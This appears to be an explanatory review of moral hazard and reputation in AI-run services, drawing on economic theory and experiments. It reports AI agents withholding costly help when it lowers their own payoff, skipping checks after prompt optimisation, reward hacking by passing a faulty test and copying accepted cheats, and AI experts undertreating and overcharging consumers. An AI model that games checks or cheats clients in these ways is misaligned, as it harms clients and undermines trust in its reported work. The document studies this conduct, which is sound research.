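# Moral Hazard in Services Run by AI: Effort, Reputation and Payment

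## Hidden effort, ratings and what changes when the provider is software

Moral hazard arises when one party pays for the results of another's choices but cannot observe those choices. It is common in services. The client of a lawyer, mechanic or translator sees the bill and the finished work, but seldom how much effort went into it, so the provider can save money by doing less than the client paid for. The usual remedies are repeat business, public ratings and payment rules, and economists have worked out in some detail when they are effective.

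Companies now sell answers from AI models by the request, and AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) write software, do research and negotiate for the people who deploy them. Clients usually cannot see which model did the job or how much computation it used. Whether the old remedies for hidden effort work here is an open question.

### A barber and a web service

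Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, use a barber as their example. Every client needs a careful shave, but care takes time and the client pays either way, so a barber who rushes can serve more clients. The result does not prove how hard the barber tried, because a cut may come from haste or from the client moving.

Adverse selection is a different problem, in which clients can't see how capable a provider is. Jurca and Faltings use web services as their example. Some services are better than others because providers have different hardware and algorithms, but each service runs every request through the same program. The provider therefore doesn't choose to treat some requests worse than others, and a client who gets a bad answer has either had bad luck or picked a weak provider.

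*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) puts both problems into one small model. The value of a finished job, Z, depends on the provider's type θ (its ability), its action a (its effort) and chance. The provider receives a payment p(Z) and bears a cost c(θ, a). The client can't observe the provider's ability, which creates adverse selection, or its effort, which creates moral hazard, so the contract can make payment depend only on Z.

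Under adverse selection, ratings from past clients help predict the next client's experience because the provider stays the same. Under moral hazard, the barber can behave differently from one shave to the next, so past shaves predict little by themselves. Ratings matter here because a bad one drives away future business. Jurca and Faltings call the first role signalling and the second sanctioning.

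### When the threat of a bad rating is enough

The sanctioning role rests on a simple condition. Suppose a provider earns the same profit in every period from honest work. Cheating once brings an extra gain G. Clients find out at the end of the period and never come back. Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit in the next period; it is below 1 because money later is worth less than money now, and because the business may not last. The profit that a cheat gives up is then worth d + d² + d³ + … times the profit of one period, and that sum equals d/(1 − d). Cheating is unprofitable when

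G ≤ d/(1 − d) × profit per period.

Suppose a provider earns a profit of 10 per period, has a discount factor of 0.9 and could gain 60 by cheating. The multiplier is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so cheating would lose it future profits worth 90. This is more than the 60 it would gain, so the provider does better by staying honest.

Modest changes to the assumptions make cheating profitable. With a discount factor of 0.8, the future loss falls to 40, less than the 60 gained by cheating once. Cheating is also profitable at 0.9 if word takes one period longer to spread, because the provider cheats twice, gaining 60 + 54 = 114 in today's money and losing only 81. If only half of all cheating is discovered, the expected loss from cheating once is 45, again less than 60.

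The condition also holds only if the firm has a profit to lose, and competition tends to remove that profit. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, started from a market in which no court enforces promises about quality. If competition pushes the price of a high-quality good down to its cost, an honest firm has no profit to lose, so every firm cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality. In Klein and Leffler's solution, buyers pay a premium above the good's cost, and a firm stays honest as long as the stream of premiums is worth more than one round of cheating. Money sunk into assets the firm cannot resell, such as advertising, also gives it something to lose.

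Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the whole schedule of prices that this implies. The working paper that preceded the article, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives the derivation in a few lines. A firm that always delivers quality q earns the price minus c(q), for ever. A firm that cuts quality to the legal minimum q₀ and then leaves the market, which Shapiro calls the "fly-by-night" strategy, earns the price minus c(q₀), once. The first is at least as good as the second when

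price ≥ c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)],

where r is the interest rate per period. The bracket is what the firm saves by cheating, in other words G, and the formula is the earlier condition in another form, since d = 1/(1 + r). In the example r is about 0.11, and the smallest profit that keeps the provider honest is about 6.7 per period. A provider earning 10 is safe and one earning 5 is not.

In Shapiro's model, infrequent sales, long delays before buyers notice poor quality, buyers who are slow to revise their opinion, and attributes that are hard to judge even after purchase all act like a higher interest rate, r, and raise the premium. That last problem defines credence goods, which are services whose necessity or quality the buyer cannot fully judge even after receiving them. A minimum quality standard lowers the premium honest firms need because it reduces what a firm can save by cheating.

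Three of Klein and Leffler's stated assumptions matter here: buyers share what they know at no cost, managers want wealth and place no value on honesty for its own sake, and a firm that buyers have abandoned cannot start again in the same industry under a new name.

### Ratings among human sellers

Online marketplaces made it possible to design how news about sellers reaches buyers, which Klein and Leffler had taken for granted. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a site much like eBay. Buyers see how many negative ratings a seller received in the last N sales, they bid, and the winner pays. The seller chooses between high and low effort only after being paid. High effort makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. The buyer then rates the outcome, and the seller's profile changes.

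Dellarocas (2005), in *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, found that even the best rating system of this kind falls short of the ideal, by an amount that depends on how likely a seller who did the work is to get a bad rating anyway. This is because buyers must actually punish sellers for bad ratings if the threat is to work, and they cannot tell an unlucky seller from a lazy one. The length of the published record does not change the best achievable result, so a profile that shows only the latest rating can do as well as one that sums up years of ratings.

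All this assumes that buyers report truthfully, which takes time and may bring them trouble. Jurca and Faltings proposed first asking the provider whether the service succeeded. A provider who admits a failure refunds the client, and nobody files a rating. If the provider claims success and the client disagrees, the provider's reputation suffers and the client pays a small fine. When clients return often enough, both sides behaving honestly is one stable outcome. In others, clients put up with occasional bad service because complaining is costly and the alternatives are no better.

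Evidence from people broadly supports the theory. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels compared laboratory markets with and without online feedback and found that feedback made trade substantially more efficient. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) assembled the histories of a panel of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to -8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

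An earlier version of *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* models this pattern. In the model, the first bad rating lowers the value of the seller's reputation, so the seller has less to protect and puts in less effort. The rise in complaints before an exit is also consistent with sellers exploiting a good reputation before they leave. But ratings measure outcomes, not effort, and a seller whose business is failing for other reasons may also ship late, annoy customers and then close. The eBay data therefore make deliberate cheating plausible but don't prove it in any given case.

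### Five ways around a rating system

Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, list five weaknesses that a seller who understands the rating system can exploit.

- Reputation lag: buyers pay at once and discover the cheating days later, so a seller can cheat many of them before the first bad rating appears.
- Initial window: where buyers rely on their own experience alone, a new buyer is exposed until that buyer has found sellers worth trusting.
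- Value imbalance: if a rating for a small sale counts as much as a rating for a large one, a seller can be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones.
- Re-entry: a seller with a bad record opens a new account and starts afresh.
- Exit: a seller who is about to leave the market has no more use for a good name and can cheat freely.

Each of these breaks the condition G ≤ d/(1 − d) × profit in a different way. Reputation lag and value imbalance make G larger. Re-entry shrinks the seller's loss, because its profits resume under another name. A seller about to exit has a discount factor of zero (d = 0). In the initial window, the buyer has no record to consult and the seller has no reputation with that buyer to lose.

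Kerr and Cohen then tested how much these exploits earn. They simulated a marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers: 250 who were honest, 250 who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed a cheating script. Buyers learned the outcome of a sale after 14 days and always reported it truthfully. The simulation was run with each of five published reputation systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, buyers use only their own experience. In the Beta Reputation System, TRAVOS, and Yu and Singh's system, they also use other buyers' reports. In Basic Trunits, the market operator holds a seller's "trust units" against each sale, and the seller forfeits them by cheating. The table gives the average profit of a cheating seller as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the second half of a 1,000-day run.

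| Reputation system | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Re-entry | Several exploits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122% | 139% | 146% | 5,573% | 6,765% |
| Beta Reputation System | 63% | 59% | 126% | 229% | 288% |
| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 310% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 263% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 292% | 578% |

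Four of the five systems beat the random cheat, the opponent that designers of such systems had usually tested against, but none beat re-entry. The cheating sellers also did not need to know which system they faced. They opened several accounts, tried a different exploit on each, and stopped using the accounts that failed.

The simulation was harsh in that two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, new accounts were free, and a seller who cheated shipped nothing at all. It was generous in assuming that every buyer reports truthfully, since some real buyers do not report, or do not report truthfully. Kerr and Cohen chose the settings of each exploit more or less arbitrarily and did not tune them. The sellers were programs following scripts written by people, so the figures measure what a program could earn by cheating, but not whether an AI agent left to decide for itself would cheat.

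### What changes with software

For a service that runs on AI models, effort mostly means paying for computation, and the amount depends on which model handles the job and how long it runs. Zhang and colleagues count compute among the costs of effort. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that where quality depends on computation, prices may rise with the stakes of the transaction. Clients would then pay extra for computation they cannot observe.

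The contrast between the barber and the web service no longer holds when a provider can choose a different model for each request. Jurca and Faltings could treat a web service as a case of adverse selection because one program served everybody. A provider with several models can send an easy question to a cheap one, which may be sensible and harmless, but it can do the same with a hard question from a client who is unlikely to check. Zhang and colleagues point out that billing by the token, the unit of text in which language models work, creates a temptation in the other direction, because an agent paid by length gains from long answers.

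Copies and identities also cost little. Shahidi and colleagues note that software copies at negligible cost, so the supply of AI agents has practically no limit, and Zhang and colleagues let one agent work on many jobs at once, with computing cost as the main constraint. This matters for Klein and Leffler's proof, in which a premium high enough to keep firms honest exists only if a cheating firm cannot expand its sales too much during the round in which it cheats. At an interest rate of 5% per period, the limit is an increase of 20 times its honest output. Klein and Leffler reasonably thought this easy to meet, since a factory could hardly expand that much in one round. A software provider that can start a thousand copies before the first complaint appears might exceed the limit, if it can find the clients.

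Shahidi and colleagues expect Sybil identities (many accounts controlled by one party) to become harder to detect once agents carry out much of the activity online. In Kerr and Cohen's simulation, sellers who offered the same goods through many accounts at once earned three to five times as much as ordinary honest sellers, even though they delivered every time.

Clients can use software too, which may push the other way. A buyer's agent can read every review and monitor a contract at little cost, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents will also make identity checks cheaper. If clients' programs test each delivery within seconds and post the result, the reputation lag shrinks and ratings discipline providers more strongly. We can't determine from theory alone which effect is larger.

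The most fundamental change is in the provider's objective. Klein and Leffler's argument depends on managers wanting wealth, but Shahidi and colleagues observe that an AI agent gets no utility from being paid. What it pursues comes from its training and from the instructions of the people who deploy it. Its discount factor, the weight it gives to later profit, comes from the same sources. A barber has next year's rent to think about, while an agent that handles one job and then stops has no future income of its own.

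It therefore matters who makes the choice. In some services, a firm automates the work but its managers still set the quality. A company that hosts AI models and quietly replaces a large one with a small one is a firm of the kind Klein and Leffler described, with a new cost structure, and the software only carries out the decision. In other services, the firm tells an AI agent to run the business, and the agent picks the model, the amount of computation and what to tell the client. Tests of what deployed services deliver are evidence about the first kind of service. Studying the second kind requires experiments that change the agent's payoffs or instructions and record what it does. Zhang and colleagues mention a mixed case, in which a company has trained an agent to maximise the company's profits, so the agent makes the choice but the motive is the firm's. They also allow for agents that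 act against clients because of a fault in training, without profiting anyone.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless hold that adverse selection, moral hazard and reputation will persist in markets for AI labour, because these forces arise wherever information is incomplete, whatever the participants are like. Their position paper offers a model but no experiment. It is hard to dispute that information will be incomplete, since a client who cannot see the work knows as little about a program's effort as about a person's. But their claim about how agents will behave is a prediction, and it could be wrong in two ways. An agent trained to be conscientious may do the full job even when the client would never find out, in which case ratings would not be needed to prevent shirking. Or an agent may cut corners for reasons unrelated to profit, and keep doing so however much future business it would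 lose from a bad rating.

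## Do AI models cut hidden effort when it does not pay them?

To test whether an AI agent holds back effort, an experimenter can keep the job the same, vary what the agent gains from it, and record what the agent does. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) does this with a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game, which adapts a 1982 model by the economist Bengt Holmström. In that model, the members of a team share the value they produce, but each bears the full cost of their own effort. A member works only if their share of the value exceeds that cost, so some work that would benefit the team as a whole goes undone.

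### Paying to help a partner

In the two-player version, each agent owns a case, a list of options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and the owner can't tell which. In one example, the first agent's options are worth 13, 8, 6 and 2 points, and the 13-point option is unsafe. The right choice is the 8-point option, but an agent that sees only the values will probably take the 13-point one.

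The game has four stages:

1. Observation: each agent reads its own case.
2. Work: each agent either answers an easy question, such as which of its options has the lowest value, or pays a query cost k to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. It can't do both.
3. Note: an agent that paid for the query can post an unsigned warning.
4. Final choice: each agent reads the warnings and picks an option from its own case.

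A correct answer to the easy question earns 0.35 and the right final choice earns 0.15. Each agent normally earns another 0.50 if both make the right final choice. The query, which is the hidden effort, costs the agent k plus the 0.35 it could have earned on the easy question, and the fact it uncovers is useful only in the partner's case.

To isolate the effect of the payoff, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always does its part. The agent's own final choice then comes out right whatever it does at the work stage, and the team succeeds only if the agent helps. Success is worth 2 × 0.50 = 1.00 to the two players together, and Malenfant varied the share of this sum, α, that goes to the agent. The agent's payoffs are

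helping: 0.15 + α × 1.00 − k

not helping: 0.15 + 0.35

These are equal when

α = 0.35 + k.

Suppose a query costs 0.10 and the agent receives 40% of the team's reward. If the agent helps, the team gains 1.00, of which the agent receives 0.40 and its partner 0.60. The agent gives up 0.45 to help, so it ends up 0.05 worse off. An agent that cares only about its own payoff will not help until its share reaches 45%.

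### Models that follow their own payoff, and models that don't

Malenfant tested five models on 67 combinations of cost and share, and each model made 45 decisions per combination. Three models had a threshold share at which they began to help more than half the time. The thresholds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were closest to the formula, with a mean error of 0.013 across nine query costs. The error was 0.024 for NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had no such threshold because they helped more than half the time at every combination.

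The table shows how often each model helped, depending on what helping did to its own payoff.

| Model | Helping costs the agent | Makes no difference | Helping pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Sol and Nemotron behaved like the provider of economic theory. In 1,395 decisions where helping would have cost them something, neither helped once.

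Opus is harder to describe. Its small error is consistent with the 46.3% because the error measures only where the model switches near the break-even point. Opus helped in 14.8% of cases when helping would cost it 0.05, but it often helped more when the sacrifice was larger, the reverse of what a cost-conscious agent would do.

Malenfant also asked each model 1,005 questions about the payoffs, and Opus, Muse and Fable answered all of them correctly, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the generosity. Fable typically acknowledged that it would earn 0.05 more by not helping and refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Such statements don't prove what caused the choice, and the prompt had asked for a short reason that included a check of safety or format.

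The wording also limits how far the result extends to paid services. Fable was preventing a choice that the game labelled unsafe. A provider that runs a cheaper model than it promised usually delivers a somewhat worse answer and endangers nobody. Fable might not do unpaid work just to make a market report more thorough.

### The same models with a real partner

In the full game, both players are AI models, so helping succeeds only if the agent writes a correct warning and its partner uses it. The table shows the share of agents that paid for the query at each cost when the team reward was split equally.

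| Query cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 48.9% | 55.6% |
| 0.10 | 98.9% | 90.0% | 38.9% | 26.7% |
| 0.15 | 98.9% | 86.7% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.20 | 77.8% | 53.3% | 31.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 20.0% | 1.1% |
| 0.40 | 4.4% | 13.3% | 24.4% | 0.0% |

Fable, which almost always made the sacrifice with a scripted partner, stopped helping here while the cost of helping was still low. Muse's rate also fell, from 76.7% to 3.3%, but mainly because it stopped giving valid answers, so its figures are weak evidence of how willing it was to help.

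Caution may explain part of the drop. At a query cost of 0.10, each agent earns 0.55 if both help and 0.35 if neither does. If only one helps, the helper loses 0.10 and the other earns 0.50. Helping is therefore the better choice only if the partner is more than 90% likely to help. An agent that doubts its partner does better to answer the easy question, even if it would cooperate with a reliable partner.

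Fable also had trouble playing the game. Its teams never succeeded, even when the query was free, and only about half its agents kept to the required format throughout. Malenfant's experiments don't establish how much of Fable's decline came from the cost, doubt about the partner or difficulty with the later stages, but they show that a model's behaviour in a simplified test can be a poor guide to its behaviour in a longer job.

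Sol changed in the opposite direction. Once the query costs more than 0.15, an agent whose partner helps earns more by not helping in return. Up to a cost of 0.30, though, both agents still do better if both help. A player that cared only about its own payoff would stop helping at 0.15. Sol helped in 70% to 80% of cases at costs from 0.20 to 0.30 and almost stopped only at 0.40, which looks more like a player that cares about the pair's total payoff.

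Some models helped less in larger groups. In the full game, the team earns its reward only if everyone chooses correctly, so with ten agents and a query cost of 0.10, helping is worthwhile only if each of the others helps with a probability of about 99%. Opus helped in 90.0% of cases in pairs but only 14.7% in groups of ten, where Sol still helped in 96.0%.

Malenfant also tested whether signing the warnings mattered, using 13 open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download). On average, signatures changed the rate of helping by only 0.2 percentage points. This is weak evidence against reputation effects, because a good reputation brought no benefit in later games.

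### Good results without the effort

A different experiment by Malenfant made the score the explicit target. A program called GEPA repeatedly rewrote the models' instructions and kept the versions that scored best. The success rate of Muse's teams rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which Muse paid for queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The rewritten instructions relied on a shortcut. In the practice games, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so an agent could avoid it without any warning. When Malenfant removed this pattern, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the lowest-valued option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of the first set of games and 100% of the second.

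A client who paid only for results would not have noticed the shortcut until the cases changed. The shortcut may be acceptable if the pattern is permanent, since it saves the team a query. But a record of good results doesn't show that the provider did the checking, and a client who needs the checking for unusual cases may find out too late that it was skipped. Malenfant's proposed remedy, an optimiser called CREDIT, replays each game without the query and gives extra credit only to queries that improved the outcome. Muse's instructions then led it to query every time, and its teams succeeded under all three patterns.

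### Offers of money

Other researchers have offered models a bonus. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. They ran each model 20 times on each task. Some prompts promised $0.50 per correct answer, some stated that there was no pay, and a control prompt didn't mention money. Half of the prompts that mentioned pay also told the model that it was a human participant.

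Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. When offered money, individual models did better on some tasks and worse on others, with no consistent pattern. Most differences were within 10 percentage points, or two answers out of 20.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that the models have "no effort margin to adjust", because a fixed computation handles every question. Their experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Many current models can vary how long they reason before answering, and the researchers set this to "high" wherever a model adapted its reasoning, which removed much of the choice that a bonus might have affected. Four of the eight tasks were also so easy that average accuracy was already 90% or more.

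Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared a verbal incentive with a change in resources. The experiment used 60 office tasks covering scheduling, table analysis, questions about documents and project planning. Half the prompts were neutral, and the other half added a warning that "your bonus and continued employment depend on demonstrating success". Su also varied the resources, either giving every task to a small DeepSeek model with one attempt, or sending the more valuable tasks to the larger Kimi K3.1 Pro with more room to reason and one retry after a failed check. The experiment had 240 runs in total.

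With the small model, the warning lowered the number of successes from 54 to 52 out of 60 (p = 0.62, so a difference at least this large would often arise by chance). A test of this size could easily miss a small effect. With the extra resources, all 60 tasks succeeded under either prompt. The improvement came almost entirely from the 15 scheduling tasks, where the success rate rose from 0.60 to 1.00 under neutral wording. In the other three groups, almost all tasks had already succeeded without the extra resources.

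Su supplied a better model, a larger budget and a second attempt, all at once. These extra resources did not make an agent try harder, and the cost per task rose 4.8 times. The value produced per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62. Su calculated that the extra spending would have paid for itself only if the small model had succeeded less than about 21% of the time. A provider that keeps the savings from using a small model faces the same trade-off, which here favours the small model. Whoever sets the computing budget has already chosen much of the effort before the agent reads about any bonus.

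### When a payoff reaches the agent

Malenfant's payoffs were also just words in a prompt, and no model received any money, so a contrast between real incentives and words cannot explain why these results differ.

Su's partial explanation is that if two situations offer an agent the same options and payoffs, the best option is the same in both. So a promised bonus can affect a rational agent's choice only by changing what the agent can do, what it gets, or what it believes about either. Su therefore sets three conditions for a genuine incentive: the agent can see a definite quantity before it acts, that quantity depends on a checked result, and it changes the agent's options or payoff.

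In the experiments, an agent's response to a payoff depends on the goal it has when it reads about the payoff. Malenfant's prompt gave the agent a private payoff to maximise, and changing the numbers changed how the options ranked. In *Artificial Effort*, every prompt already asked for the most accurate answer possible, and the bonus rewarded that same answer. Doing less gained the model nothing, so even a model that only maximised its payoff would have had no reason to behave differently.

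A payoff thus affects an agent's choice when it is part of the agent's objective and changes which option serves that objective best. Fable calculated its payoff correctly but pursued an objective that didn't include it, so changing the payoff made little difference.

A larger fee or the threat of a bad rating may not make an AI agent put in more effort unless the firm's future profit is part of the agent's goal. Without that goal, a bad rating may concern only the firm's managers. A firm can add the goal with one line of instructions, which gives the agent a reason both to protect its rating and to save on work that nobody will check.

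The wording of a prompt can still change how well a model works. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), prompts that stressed the importance of a competition and the need to do well improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The improved text won 76.8% of comparisons, with the largest gains in essays and the smallest in translation. Both versions of the prompt offered the same outcome, funding for a children's hospital, so the demand for good work caused the improvement. This is evidence against the claim that models always work at their maximum.

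Talk of money does sometimes have an effect. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results across models, but the threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of a gain in every model except Llama 3. Discouraging text reliably reduced effort. The claim that offering money in words changes nothing is therefore accurate for the two experiments with checkable answers but too strong as a general rule.

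### Cheating that spreads once it is accepted

Agents can also cut corners when no payment is involved. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. Vaid told agents not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a problem they couldn't solve as specified.

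Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Vaid found that most of the gap was explained by one sentence that only the teams had received, which said the system would accept their code if it passed the tests they could see. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not receive it. The sentence offered no money and did not lift the ban on cheating.

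When the team's records showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A note that an audit had overturned the approval and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

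This is awkward for rating systems, which rely on news of punishment to deter others, because here the news included a working example of how to cheat. A public rating is less likely than a shared code archive to teach others to cheat, since it normally shows a provider's score but not its method. A registry that publishes full details of each offence might do more harm than one that publishes only the verdict.

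Warnings worked much better before a cheat had gained approval. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labelled "accepted". Cheating also spread without labels. Vaid planted one cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' work. When honest agents stayed silent, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

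Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another research group found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a ranking from one set of tasks may not hold on another.

Vaid's agents faced an unusual problem because honest work could never pass the check. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks. The cheats did not clearly save any effort, but they are evidence that agents may try to pass the check instead of serving the client. This harms the client as surely as laziness does, but making honest work more profitable would not necessarily prevent it.

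### No client in the room

Malenfant's scripted test told each agent exactly what it would gain or lose. A provider's agent in an ordinary market would have to work out for itself that a cheaper model saves money, that the client is unlikely to notice, and how much a complaint would cost. Sol's precision therefore shows that it can follow a stated private payoff, but not that it would discover a profitable way to shirk.

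None of these experiments has a client who chooses a provider, pays it and can go elsewhere. Malenfant describes a closer case, in which Kirshner, Pan and Wu let some models choose contracts and others choose costly effort. The models that set the terms preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust. To study whether customers can keep AI sellers honest, researchers need a market with customers, such as one where AI experts under different instructions can defraud their clients, or one where merchants react to lost sales.

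## Expert services sold by AI agents, compared with human sellers

Economists study dishonest experts in laboratory markets where customers can refuse to buy. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) reports an experiment of this kind with 936 students. Researchers have since repeated it with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so human and AI sellers can be compared under nearly the same rules.

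A car owner knows that the car won't start, but not why. Dulleck and colleagues describe three ways in which a mechanic can exploit this:

- Undertreatment: the repair is too small to fix the fault, so the owner pays and the car still doesn't run.
- Overtreatment: the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs and charges for them.
- Overcharging: the repair is right, but the bill includes work the mechanic didn't do, such as changing a filter.

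Undertreatment is closer to withheld effort than overtreatment or overcharging is. It is also easier to notice, because an owner who was overtreated or overcharged still gets back a working car.

### The rules of the market

The market has four experts and four consumers. Each consumer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. Each round has four steps:

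1. Every expert posts a price for each treatment, in whole numbers from 1 to 11.
2. Each consumer sees all the prices and either picks an expert or stays out and receives 1.6.
3. The expert learns which problem the consumer has, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two posted prices.
4. The consumer finds out whether the problem is solved and what it cost.

The same eight players meet for 16 rounds.

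Suppose an expert posts a price of 4 for a minor treatment, which costs 2 to provide, and 8 for a major treatment, which costs 6. If a consumer has a big problem, the expert earns 8 − 6 = 2 by providing the major treatment. The expert earns 8 − 2 = 6 by providing the minor treatment at the major price, because the consumer has already agreed to pay. If the problem is small, the expert earns 4 − 2 = 2 by acting honestly, 6 by overcharging and only 2 by overtreating. A self-interested expert therefore gives everyone the minor treatment and charges everyone for the major one.

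Consumers who expect this know that only half of all problems will be solved. On average they receive 5 minus the higher price, which is more than 1.6 only if that price is 3 or less. At a price of 3, the eight players together earn 12 per round, whereas they would earn 24 with honest treatment.

Two rules could close the gap. Under *liability*, the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment but still allows overcharging. Under *verifiability*, the consumer can see which treatment the expert gave and pays the price of that treatment, which rules out overcharging. The expert then prefers whichever treatment has the larger markup. Prices of 3 for the minor treatment and 7 for the major one bring a profit of 1 on either, so the expert has no reason to choose the wrong one. Prices of 6 and 8 bring a profit of 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so the expert is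 tempted to undertreat. If consumers understand this and buy only where the markups are equal, verifiability should work as well as liability, and both should produce the full 24.

### Why a known last round weakens reputation

In some versions of the market, consumers can recognise the experts and avoid one that cheated them. But everyone knows that round 16 is the last. An expert has no future business to protect in that round, so it cheats. Good behaviour in round 15 therefore can't earn it trust in round 16, and it cheats in round 15 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, so the expert cheats in all of them.

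Dulleck and colleagues found an exception when experts compete. If every expert cheats at the same low price in the last rounds, a consumer loses nothing by returning to one who gave good service earlier. Experts can therefore win repeat business by being honest. In some equilibria (patterns of play from which nobody gains by deviating alone), experts charge 5 in the first nine rounds and treat consumers properly often enough to keep them buying. Cheating throughout is also an equilibrium, so we can't predict from theory alone what players will do.

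### How people behaved

The students had only private reputations. Consumers recognised the experts and remembered their own dealings with them, but nobody saw how an expert had treated others. In the competitive market without liability or verifiability, experts undertreated 73% of the big problems consumers brought to them when they had no reputation, and 64% when they had a private one. Overcharging fell from 79% to 62%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

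One reason may be that much of the cheating went undetected. An expert who undertreats everybody still satisfies the half of its clients who have small problems, and nobody can detect overcharging. Dulleck and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, in which cheating was always detected and reputation had a large effect.

Some of the students behaved unselfishly. When Dulleck and colleagues paired each consumer with one anonymous expert, with no rules against fraud, 27% of experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. In paired markets without liability, consumers bought in 57% of cases after a successful treatment but in only 32% after being undertreated.

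Liability worked much better than verifiability. With liability and competition, consumers bought at least 98% of the time. In the paired markets, verifiability had no significant effect on trade, partly because experts posted equal markups only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally if the experts had been honest.

People can also be much more honest than these students. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a single round with American participants recruited online. Only 15% to 20% of experts chose to overcharge, and about 30% intended to cheat at least one consumer. AI sellers look much worse compared with these participants than with the students. Some of the difference between the two human groups comes from the method. Erlei asked all experts what they would do with each of four consumers, while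 Dulleck and colleagues counted what happened to consumers who actually bought. The students also played 16 rounds, and both undertreatment and overcharging became more common with experience.

### One round with AI experts

The GPT-5.1 study gave expert agents one of three objectives, or none in the default group. Self-interested experts were told to maximise their own payoff, fair-minded experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the consumer, and efficiency-minded experts to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Consumers did not know which objective, if any, an expert had.

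The researchers ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of instruction and rule. With neither liability nor verifiability, the default and self-interested experts always intended to give the minor treatment and charge for the major one. Fair-minded and efficiency-minded experts mostly treated consumers honestly. Consumers bought only from the efficiency-minded experts, who charged an average of 2 for the minor treatment and 6 for the major one. The other three groups charged 7 or 8 for the major treatment.

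Under verifiability, consumers bought from sellers they should have avoided. Self-interested experts posted average prices of 5 and 9, a markup of 3 on either treatment, and no consumers bought from them. Default experts posted 4 and 7, which made undertreatment more profitable, and every consumer bought. With half the problems unsolved at a price of 4, those consumers could expect a payoff of 1, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out. They seem to have compared prices and ignored the markups. Avoiding the self-interested experts was still wise, because those experts widely intended to undertreat even when they gained nothing by it.

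Under liability, every consumer bought. Default and self-interested experts still overcharged when they could, but this only moved money from consumers to experts.

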